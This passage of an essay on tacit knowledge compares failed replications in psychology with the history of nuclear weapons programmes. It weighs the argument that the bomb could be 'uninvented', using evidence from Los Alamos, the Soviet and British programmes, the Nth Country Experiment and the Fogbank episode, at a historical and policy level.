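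These results make it unlikely that most of the ten failures were due to mistakes an expert could spot on paper. They are weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the experts gave their advice in writing and the design did not include anyone working beside the replicators for a week, as Checkhov did. Still, results for nine of the ten findings varied very little between sites. If the effects had depended on an experimenter's knack, some of the laboratories would probably have had it.

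Some evidence, however, suggests that the replicators may have lacked the necessary expertise. According to *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, the 2015 replications that required moderate or greater expertise mostly found effects near zero, with a few larger ones, while those that required little expertise did not show this pattern. The original results of the two groups had looked similar. But the analysis is preliminary, and complicated experiments may also give the original researchers more chances to find a false positive.

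Many Labs 4 tested more directly whether the original authors' help matters, although for only one finding, the claim from terror management theory that people reminded of their own death defend their view of the world more strongly. Some laboratories used a protocol developed with the original authors. Others designed their own and, according to the Center for Open Science, had little or no particular expertise in the area. The 21 laboratories tested 2,220 people and could not reproduce the effect under either condition. The overall difference between people reminded of death and the others was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The project therefore couldn't show whether the authors' advice helps, because advice can't make a replication succeed if the effect doesn't exist.

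A later reanalysis, described on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, tried many combinations of assumptions, and most gave evidence against the effect. Defenders of the theory might reply that the laboratories had failed to make people think about death. *Registered Replication Report* suggests that this is not especially difficult, since 22 laboratories in 11 countries did so when they repeated a different study from the same theory with 3,447 people. This effect on their thoughts was stronger when the laboratories measured it without a delay.

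None of these projects gives the percentage of failures due to missing skill. The cancer project shows that papers routinely omit necessary details, and Many Labs 5 shows that expert advice made almost no difference to replications of ten doubtful findings.

### How psychologists handle the problem now

In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 replication projects in the Netherlands, most of them in psychology. They interviewed the lead researchers and about 20 colleagues, and observed six experiments. Many of the replicators had expected simply to follow instructions. One found something different in the original paper each time she reread it, and another said that her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to the original authors.

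Skill mattered in the laboratory too. One assistant had to learn a "strict and cold" manner to put participants under stress. She practised and copied her supervisor, who also liked trainees to go through the procedure themselves. Another assistant, learning to use an eye tracker, received three telephone numbers and advice to practise on a roommate. These are plausible examples of tacit knowledge in psychology, although the study wasn't designed to measure how much such skills affect results.

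The replicators knew about the regress and responded to it in practice by pre-registering their studies, which means recording the methods and the criteria for success before collecting the data. Some sent their plans to the original authors for comment. In one project, the original researchers had reported that 98 per cent of participants behaved as predicted. The replicators debated whether 50 or 75 per cent should count as a successful repeat, and chose 75 partly because they expected reviewers to find 50 too lenient.

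Pre-registration lets researchers have much of the argument before anyone knows whom the result will favour. It cannot give them a skill they lack, and it does not end every dispute. Members of one team agreed about their data but argued at length over whether to call the result a replication, because some had come to think their own criteria were too strict. Other replicators ran extra analyses when the expected effect failed to appear. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues also found that replicators rarely drew conclusions about the underlying theory. One was still sure the effect was real and said his team just could not show it in the laboratory.

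### When missing skill is a fair defence

The objection that replicators lack the necessary skill deserves more weight if someone raises it before the results are known. In the cancer project, reviewers did not object to a plan to use different Ewing's sarcoma cell lines from those in the original study. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers argued that the different cell lines might be the reason. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, although it matched the original. Such objections may be right, but someone has to test them, and until then the negative result should count. The psychologists whose studies were repeated in Many Labs 5 had a better case because they had objected in advance, but the new experiments tested their objections and found little support for them.

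It should also be possible to pass the skill on. Checkhov's methods worked in Glasgow and on American sapphire, and then at Stanford without him. If high readings had still appeared only in Moscow after several more visits, his skill would have become a less and less convincing explanation. Passing on a skill has no fixed deadline, and Western physicists were reasonable to have doubts before 1999. A researcher involved in the Dutch study argues on the blog Trial and Error that one failed replication is never decisive, but that repeated failures make a claim increasingly hard to defend.

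The original study has to meet the same standard. Replication Index, a blog critical of much research in social psychology, criticises commentators for blaming failed replications on subtle differences in procedure without examining the originals as closely. If small differences can make an effect disappear, the original researchers need to show that they controlled them, and a single experiment on a few dozen people rarely does. Blaming such differences may also weaken psychologists' claims more than physicists'. The Q of sapphire is a property of the crystal even if only a few people can measure it, but a psychological effect that appears only when certain experimenters run the study is poor evidence for a claim about how people behave in general.

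## Copying the atomic bomb, and the argument that it could be uninvented

A nuclear test leaves little doubt about whether a bomb works, whereas psychologists can argue for years over whether a study has replicated. Several countries have also tried to build much the same bomb. The Soviet Union had a stolen description of it, and Britain had people who had helped to make the original, so their programmes are good evidence of what documents and people can pass on.

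In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi used this record to challenge the belief that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. A group of American defence scholars had likened the discovery of these weapons to that of fire, and had written that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that the physics would survive in textbooks, but thought that other necessary knowledge might not. Their argument has four premises:

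1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics, drawings and data.
2. People acquire this knowledge through contact or long practice, and it can die out if nobody uses it.
3. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody would have the knowledge any more.
4. Later builders could not recover it from documents and surviving weapons alone, and there is no reason in principle why recreating a skill should be easier than creating it the first time.

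Mackenzie and Spinardi concluded that a country wanting nuclear weapons after such a gap would have to reinvent much of the technology. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, they wrote that this would be possible but "much harder than commonly thought". They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. With good inspection and intelligence, other countries might then notice the effort before it produced a weapon.

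Their evidence came from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, from interviews with weapons designers and from the later programmes of other countries.

### Los Alamos, planned for 43 people

By April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber lectured to the first recruits at Los Alamos, physicists had worked out the basic idea of an atomic bomb. Some thought the only difficulty would be producing the fissile material, plutonium or enriched uranium. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. The first plans provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and 5 secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

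Part of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of elsewhere, but much of it came from practical work that the physicists had not foreseen. They had expected to buy a gun from the military for the simpler of their two designs, but ended up developing most of it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists who were used to handling tiny samples. The other design required the physics of fluids, which few of them knew well, and their early work on it was "too formal and mathematical". They got most of the simple physical intuitions they needed from talking with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British expert on fluid motion.

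Taylor's help is a plausible example of tacit knowledge, but the laboratory's worst crisis did not come from a lack of tacit knowledge. In the spring of 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from a reactor differed in one crucial property from the small samples they had studied before, and they had to abandon a design they had been counting on. They had lacked a measurement, which anyone could have written down once it was made.

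The growth from 43 people to 3,000 shows how badly the physicists underestimated the work, but not how much of the extra work depended on tacit skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the missing knowledge might have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They thought the history suggested otherwise, but called this conclusion tentative because historians of the project had not been investigating this question.

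### What weapons designers said about judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore in California. They kept to unclassified matters and asked about the designers' work rather than how particular weapons worked. By the late 1980s the designers relied on computer programs, which they called codes, of up to a million lines. This made weapons design as likely a field as any for explicit knowledge to replace experience.

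Bomb designers said that they could not rely on computer codes alone. One said that the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 per cent. Designers considered a prediction of a bomb's power "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the measured figure. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers therefore relied on what they called judgement, a feel for what would work and which parts of a calculation they could trust. One of them had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic".

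New weapon designers learned by working under senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals. Interviewees estimated that a newcomer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy.

Manufacturing relied on unwritten knowledge too. A weapons specialist wrote that the documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy, and that specifying everything would be "an infinite task". Factory workers learned to fill in what the documents omitted. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, factory staff asked the designers whether it mattered, and Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. Much of this looks like what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

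There is reason to be cautious about these interviews, because governments were then considering a ban on all nuclear tests, which many designers opposed. A designer who says that codes cannot replace judgement, and that judgement depends on testing, is also giving a reason to continue testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised this, but replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists did not claim that the codes were good enough either, although they might have gained from doing so.

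This reply is reasonable, but it does not address the fact that most of the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. Everyone agreed that such designs required experienced judgement. Larger and simpler weapons tolerate more error, so the interviews are better evidence about maintaining a modern arsenal than about building a first bomb.

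An episode from the laboratories' history supports the designers without depending on their opinions, though it is better evidence for the value of testing than for knowledge that nobody can write down. During a voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, staff came to trust their calculations more, especially as some of the older members left. After the pause, a test revealed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. New data corrected their mistake, and data can be recorded in a report.

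### Programmes that had a description or experienced people

If a description of the atomic bomb were enough to build one, a country that had the description should have been able to do so much faster than the United States did. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who warn that they are approximate.

| Country | Help with the design | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
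|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None from an earlier programme | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description from a spy | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | People who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | Some data left by Soviet advisers | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |

The Soviet Union got its description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. In June 1945, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed account of the design. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already had a team working on its own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

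Khariton asked for 70 people for the new design laboratory. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that Soviet scientists and engineers had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". Engineering caused the most trouble, and General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, came in to take charge of it in 1948.

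Some of this repetition may have had little to do with tacit knowledge. A team working from stolen papers has good reason to check every figure, since the papers could contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. The Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium in a country devastated by war.

Britain also had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its wartime mission, some of them in central roles. They had left their written records behind under an agreement with the Americans, so after the war they helped compile a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful. His memory was outstanding because he had been collecting the same information for the Soviet Union, and he had also taken some papers with him.

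The manual described the finished bomb well but left large gaps in how to make one. Nobody in the mission had worked on every part of the project, and its members' knowledge of working plutonium metal was "sketchy". None of them knew how to make a container that molten plutonium would not attack. In 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, with over 1,000 on weapons alone.

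The British experience is good evidence that knowing a product is different from knowing how to make it, but it is less clear that the missing knowledge was tacit. The British had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were in files in New Mexico, and an American willing to open those files could have given them the numbers. Other parts of the government were also slow to release skilled staff. The British bomb eventually differed from the American one partly by choice. The Americans had assembled their plutonium bomb on the ground, but the British wanted to complete theirs in flight for safety, so they changed the design.

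China received very little Soviet help with bomb design. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to supply a prototype bomb but went back on the agreement. Its weapons advisers would read but not speak, and their Chinese hosts remembered them as "mute monks". When the advisers left in 1960, they shredded their papers, but the Chinese could still read some of them. The Soviet Union had given much more help in other areas, supplying a reactor and training thousands of nuclear engineers. China's programme eventually involved several hundred thousand people, many of them looking for uranium and refining it.

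Pakistan may have received more help than any of them. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a successfully tested warhead. Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of it, and one official compared them to a cook who has the recipe but may still spoil the first cake. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but thinks the gift did little to speed up the programme.

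If those reports are true, Pakistan comes closest to a fair test, because it had a proven design and the material and still had to learn how to use them. But the reports depend on claims by A. Q. Khan, the controversial head of Pakistan's enrichment work, and they do not establish how urgently Pakistan tried to make weapons with what it was given.

### Equipment without experience

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which began in the mid-1970s, tried to buy what earlier programmes had had to make. It had plenty of money, a thorough search of the published literature and useful computer programs, and Western companies sold it furnaces, presses and scientific instruments. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat this as a test of black-boxing, because much of the skill that Los Alamos had needed was by then built into machines for sale.

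By 1991 Iraq still had no bomb. International inspectors dismantled the programme after that year's Gulf War and found at least five bomb designs, each better than the last but none final. One analysis called the shortage of skilled people Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel". Dennis points out that foreign intelligence agencies misjudged the programme because they did not expect Iraq to enrich uranium with calutrons, a type of machine the United States had used in the 1940s.

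Iraq also had problems besides missing skills. Israeli aircraft had bombed its main reactor in 1981, which forced it to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a more difficult route. Foreign governments intercepted some of the equipment. Iraq never produced enough fissile material for a single bomb, so even the best designers might have failed to deliver one.

Machines can also make an old skill unnecessary. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. So the difficulties of the 1940s are a poor guide to how hard the same tasks would be today, as MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted.

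Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did not have to wait for fissile material. When the laboratory opened in 1952, it had access to the national stock, as well as to diagrams and data from Los Alamos. But few of its staff had designed a nuclear weapon, and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. The first left the bomb's tower standing, and Livermore staff tried to pull it down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos got there first. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

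Livermore deliberately chose a different design from the Los Alamos bombs, using a material that Los Alamos had not used in them, so its failure is weaker evidence than a failed copy would have been. A more experienced team might have foreseen the failure, but new designs by experienced teams also fail.

### Knowing that a bomb is possible

Once the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, everyone knew that an atomic bomb could work, which gave all the later programmes an advantage over the first. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child seeing an older sister ride a bicycle. Watching her does not teach the child to balance, but after a fall the child has less reason to think cycling is impossible.

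Knowing that a bomb could be built affected governments' decisions. During the war, the French, German and Soviet governments did not think a bomb was practical enough to justify spending on the American scale. The Soviet Union moved from a modest research project to an all-out effort in 1945, because it now knew the task was feasible and felt threatened. Many people in France thought only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952. China's test in 1964 suggested to poorer countries that they might manage it too.

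Knowing what had worked also saved the Soviet Union effort. During the war the Americans had pursued two fissile materials and more than one design because they could not be sure which would succeed. An official American history published in 1945 disclosed that they had produced both materials, and it was no real secret that both designs had worked. The Soviet Union could therefore concentrate on plutonium at first, without having to enrich uranium just as quickly.

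Later hydrogen bomb programmes probably also benefited from knowing that the weapon was achievable. Doubts about whether the early designs could ever work had delayed the American programme. Three of the four countries that followed needed less time than the United States to get from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that this step may need less tacit knowledge. Designers may also have acquired much of the necessary skill while building their atomic bombs.

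The last premise of the uninvention argument is the least secure, because the knowledge that a bomb can be built would survive any period of disarmament. That knowledge is neither tacit nor a set of instructions, and a newspaper can convey it in one sentence. People who have lost a skill may have to practise as hard as its inventors did, but they know when to persist, which approaches have succeeded and how much money the task is worth.

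### How much the length of a programme reveals

The first atomic programme was also the fastest in the table, but this is weak evidence that descriptions and experienced people are of little help, because most programmes spent much of their time and money on producing fissile material. The workforce building the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000, about 15 times the technical staff of Los Alamos. Of the later countries in the table, only the Soviet Union came close to matching American resources, and none was fighting a world war. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the dates could not support any statement about how many years it takes to design a bomb.

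The record of first tests is some evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that the bomb could be uninvented. As far as they could establish, every country that had tested an atomic bomb by 1995 had succeeded at the first attempt. If designers needed judgement that they could gain only from nuclear explosions, some of those tests should have failed. The new programmes probably gained enough skill from years of work on components. Fissile material was expensive, so they had good reason to be thorough before using it. Tacit knowledge may still have mattered a good deal, but competent teams could create it for themselves.

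### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether physicists without access to secrets could design a bomb. The name came from officials' worry about how many more countries would get nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has released documents about the experiment.

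The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to produce a credible design using only open publications, with unclassified computing and technical support. They spent about three person-years on it and finished in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because they found it more interesting.

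The laboratory tried to keep the physicists from learning anything through personal contact. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because its members might otherwise give something away with "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The physicists still had expert help, however. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could describe an experiment on paper, and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result and send it back.

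The quality of the design is uncertain. Dobson recalled that after their final briefing at Livermore, a senior designer named James Frank told the physicists that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, was not convinced. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, he noted that the government had blacked out the parts of the report that would settle the question. In the passages that remain, laboratory reviewers disputed some of the physicists' numbers and called their confidence in the bomb's power unwarranted. He wrote that nothing in the report implied that anyone except the physicists expected the bomb to work as planned.

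The records released in 2025 weaken that last point. Frank introduced the official briefings by saying the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". Neither document shows how powerful the bomb would have been, but people with access to the full results evidently thought the three had done what was asked of them.

This is substantial evidence that a talented team could design a basic bomb on paper in the 1960s without learning from anyone who had built one. Not every team could have done it, since Frank ranked all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had 20 years of publications that had not existed in 1943, and they knew that a bomb was possible.

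The experiment did not test whether the physicists could have manufactured the bomb, because one appendix assumed that the country would have laboratories, factories and workshops able to produce five to ten weapons a year. The British and Soviet programmes had run into most of their difficulties in such places. Nautilus therefore goes too far in concluding from the experiment that access to fissile material, not scientific know-how, was the limiting factor.

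Frank thought know-how still mattered even when a paper design succeeded. In a briefing he recalled the post-war belief that the secret of the bomb would fit "on a few pieces of paper". He said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider it much more difficult to transfer knowledge and understanding. The National Security Archive cites MacKenzie and Spinardi to explain what he meant.

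A country or a terrorist group that obtained fissile material might also settle for a crude weapon, which would avoid much of the manufacturing. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that this would require only ordinary skills and equipment. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which stressed the need for people with experience in several fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no case of anyone trying this, but they could not rule it out. They noted that South Africa, which secretly built a small arsenal, had taken some shortcuts.

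### What uninvention could contribute to disarmament

Even if MacKenzie and Spinardi were right on every point, uninvention would only delay a country that wanted to rebuild the bomb. They argued that recreating it might be no easier than creating it, which took the United States about three years, starting from the physics of 1942. An equally determined rich country could perhaps do the same again, and it would have better computers and machine tools. A poorer country, or one trying to hide its work, would probably need longer.

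Dennis reaches a similar judgement about countries seeking their first bomb. He writes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". It causes more early failures and raises costs, which gives diplomacy and sanctions time to work. He therefore recommends that governments try to interrupt the learning of skills as well as the supply of materials. But a country can hire teachers, and he notes that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist.

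Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives the loss of skills a smaller role in a broader account. He describes a nuclear arsenal as the product of a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the connections between these parts break. Ritchie thinks no process could guarantee permanent disarmament, since a country willing to accept any cost and delay could probably rearm. He therefore looks for an adequate degree of irreversibility.

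Ritchie's best example is nuclear testing. The United States stopped its explosive tests in 1992, but from 1993 a presidential directive required it to be able to resume them within two to three years. It ran exercises and kept a list of retired staff it could call on. Ritchie cites a 2021 Johns Hopkins University study that concluded the country would still struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, thought the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

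MacKenzie and Spinardi's word "uninvention" here describes a loss of testing ability in the United States, which still had its weapons, its laboratories and a policy of staying ready to test. But the Department of Energy maintained in 2017 that it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months. The longer estimates are for tests with full instruments, so some of what the country has lost is the ability to learn from an explosion rather than to cause one.

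Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, calls irreversibility a fiction. Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, told a workshop in Britain that people can rebuild what they once built from scratch, and that doing so is "vastly easier that second time" because they know it is possible. He said the useful questions are how long rearmament would take and how much it would cost.

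Ford's objection counts against anyone who promises permanent disarmament, but neither Ritchie nor MacKenzie and Spinardi did. His claim that rebuilding would be vastly easier is less well supported. In the same speech he complained that the United States had let its weapons factories shrink so far after the Cold War that restoring them was "difficult, slow, and expensive". If a country with an existing arsenal and a large budget has such trouble expanding production, a country starting again after two generations would have at least some of the same problems.

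Slow rearmament is not necessarily safer. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, Jonathan Schell proposed that disarmed countries should keep the ability to rebuild their arsenals, so that none could gain by cheating. The plan works only if they can all rebuild at about the same speed. If their skills decayed at different rates, a country that had secretly kept its experts at work would have an advantage. Ritchie doubts that a disarmed country could stay ready for long, because fewer people would see a reason to pay for it.

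Skills can also disappear without disarmament. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this "accidental uninvention" and thought it quite plausible. If countries kept their old weapons but stopped testing and stopped designing new ones, the people with direct experience would retire, and their successors would have to decide whether an ageing part or a replacement was good enough. At a 1993 meeting at Los Alamos, one participant feared there would be "no shortage of people" willing to certify untested weapons.

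The United States has since spent heavily to prevent such a loss. Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke, whose work Ritchie discusses, describe this effort as the constant repair of laboratories and institutions as well as warheads. Even so, the country had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material used in some American warheads.

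## Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States had to learn to make again

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads. Its composition and purpose are secret. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the facility. By 2000 the government needed Fogbank again. It planned to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and keep it in service until at least 2040, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. Y-12 did not produce usable Fogbank until 2008.

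### Three precautions

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, knew from the start that Fogbank would be a problem. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left. Only a pilot plant with a few machines survived from the old facilities. The agency therefore planned to open a new facility early enough for two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that would be easier to make.

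None of these precautions went to plan. The new facility was due to open in March 2005 but started about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The agency and the contractor also disagreed about safety rules, and the agency imposed stricter ones at a late stage. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when the agency moved the plant's funding to other weapons. Work resumed in 2004 and showed that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but staff did less of this work than they had intended.

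The agency dropped the substitute early because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It had warned in its review of an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong. Better reasons for keeping Fogbank were that the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and that the computer models at Los Alamos were not yet good enough to show that a substitute would behave the same way.

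In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. It began an emergency effort called "Code Blue" and revived the search for a substitute, but it missed its September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished warhead by a year. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. The agency spent $22 million of this on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on the substitute and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant in Texas ready during the delay. Some accounts give a total of $92 million, which counts the substitute twice.

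The one-year delay almost exactly matches how late the new facility opened, as GAO pointed out, so it is a poor measure of how much knowledge the agency had lost. The agency had expected to need two years to perfect the process, and relearning took about that long. The facility opened around the spring of 2006, and the agency dates successful production from the spring of 2008. Those two years, together with the earlier work in the pilot plant, are a better estimate of the effort it took to recover the skill.

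### The missing impurity

Los Alamos gave its own account in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which quotes the article, staff used historical records to reconstruct the process in a new building that met modern health and safety requirements. The Fogbank they made was purer than the original, and this purity caused the problem.

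The old purification method left behind an impurity that slightly altered the structure of the material, and a later production step depended on that alteration. The new method removed more of the impurity, so the final product was worse. The original makers never wrote down that the impurity mattered, and they do not seem to have known. Once investigators found the cause, staff worked out how much of the impurity Fogbank needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

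Like the transformer in the TEA laser, the impurity is an example of what Collins called unrecognised knowledge, though the term fits loosely because nobody knew about it. Even a retired expert who answered every question could not have mentioned it. Anyone who repeated the old purification exactly would have got the right result without understanding why. The remedy required no special dexterity or long apprenticeship, and it could be written into a specification once the impurity was discovered.

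The departure of the old staff was a separate problem. The original team had noted production failures similar to those of the 2000s, so a veteran might at least have remembered what the plant did about them. We cannot tell how much time that would have saved.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces official answers from that August, in which the NNSA maintained that it "did not lose the recipe". The agency said that it had faced the difficulties expected when starting any complex production from scratch, and that retirements had made the task harder. It also described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

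The denial is partly right, since the agency had a recipe of sorts, and an incomplete recipe can fail even if none of it has been lost. But the agency also denied having lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, which is hard to believe because it had to find out why its product did not work. It also had an interest in sounding reassuring. In February 2009 it announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished warhead into the stockpile, but by June it had apparently not delivered one, according to a newspaper report relayed in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009).

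### What the agency still had

The agency relearned how to make Fogbank under favourable conditions. It had some records, a pilot plant, old warheads containing the material, and laboratories with many chemists and weapons scientists. It could also make the problem a national priority when the first attempts failed. The episode is therefore good evidence that a working nuclear weapons state can lose an important skill in about a decade, and that money and expertise can restore it within a few years. It is much weaker evidence for the uninvention argument, which concerns a world where nobody has practised any of these skills for two generations.

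The agency also had ways to avoid relearning a skill. By 2007 its computer models had improved enough to make a substitute for Fogbank a realistic option, and Los Alamos expected to certify one by the end of 2009. While refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, the agency found that it could not reuse an important material as planned. It spent $11 million on a replacement and then failed to produce that as well. The programme survived because the requirements changed, the number of bombs was cut sharply, and the agency could take the original material from bombs that the military no longer wanted. A country that had dismantled its whole arsenal would not have had that supply.

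According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, supporters of a proposed new warhead had used the loss of Fogbank to argue that refurbishment could not continue for ever. The group, which opposes new weapons, replies that the recovery of Fogbank shows that existing programmes are "more than sufficient". One success after an emergency effort does not establish that, but it does show that a shortage of one old material was a weak reason to design a new warhead.

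### Making plutonium pits again

The United States also had to relearn how to make pits, the plutonium cores of its warheads. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made them until 1989, and the government later gave the job to Los Alamos. The staff there knew a great deal about plutonium, but they had to match the output of Rocky Flats. This meant casting and machining the metal, analysing and inspecting it, and then joining and assembling the parts.

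Los Alamos National Laboratory described how long this took in a 2007 issue of its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. Between 1998 and 2002, staff made nine development pits for the W88, another submarine warhead, and tested them exhaustively. In 2003 they made the first pit using approved processes. They then spent about four years showing that their pits were equivalent to those from Rocky Flats. In June 2007 the laboratory received its first diamond stamp, which shows that inspectors have accepted a pit for the stockpile.

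So demonstrating that the new pits were good enough took nearly half of the nine years. Earlier manufacturers could establish this with an underground nuclear test, but this was the first pit to enter production without one. The journal's account celebrates an achievement and does not describe what went wrong, so we cannot tell how much of the nine years was due to lost skill, new equipment or certification.

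Making one acceptable pit is also much easier than making them in quantity. In October 2024 the NNSA announced that Los Alamos had produced its first accepted pit for a newer warhead, the W87-1. Congress had already told the agency to be ready to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030.

### Training designers without explosions

Inspectors can compare a new pit or batch of Fogbank with an old one, but the judgement of weapons designers is harder to check. Laura McNamara, an anthropologist, spent six years observing and working at Los Alamos from 1997 and asked how people there had acquired this judgement. McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) reports that they learned it through nuclear tests. A complicated test could take years to prepare and involve hundreds of people, from physicists to crane operators, and no single person understood all of it. Novices joined a group of specialists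 and took on more responsibility with each test.

The last American test took place in September 1992. Over the next few years the laboratory shrank from about 15,600 employees to fewer than 12,500. Between 1993 and 1996 it hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. The government then began a programme called stockpile stewardship, which pays for computer simulation, laboratory experiments and regular inspection of old warheads. Some of the experiments are "subcritical", meaning they use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

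That policy came into question in October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests to begin. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions.

Under stewardship, designers try to state how sure they are that a weapon will work. They estimate the margin *M* between the performance they expect from some part of the weapon and the minimum it needs, and compare it with the uncertainty *U* in their estimates. They want

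$$\frac{M}{U} > 1$$

and preferably well above 1. The method obliges designers to say what they don't know, and it can show where another experiment would help most. But someone still has to decide how large *U* is. Before 2007, nobody working on Fogbank could have allowed for the missing impurity, because nobody knew that it mattered.

The laboratories have also tried to preserve what older staff knew. Los Alamos started an archive of weapons documents in the early 1990s, and Sandia, which is responsible for most non-nuclear parts, videotaped groups of experts discussing past projects. The effort has continued, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) describes a research centre with a classified library and six laboratories for digitising old material.

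McNamara doubted that such collections could do what their champions hoped. People preparing for a nuclear test understood its drawings and memos through the work they were doing, which a later reader would not have done. She watched a retired scientist annotate data from a 1980s test because someone without test experience might not know what had affected the data's quality. "This is all in my head," he told her. His notes would help a successor only with the difficulties he thought to mention.

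Other government policies made it harder to preserve weapons knowledge. Critics thought a planned large electronic database would be an irresistible target for spies, and the laboratories never built it. In 1998 Sandia planned to flight-test a bomb guidance system, and its managers described the test as an exercise to keep engineers in practice. Critics accused the laboratory of evading restrictions on weapons design, and it cancelled the project.

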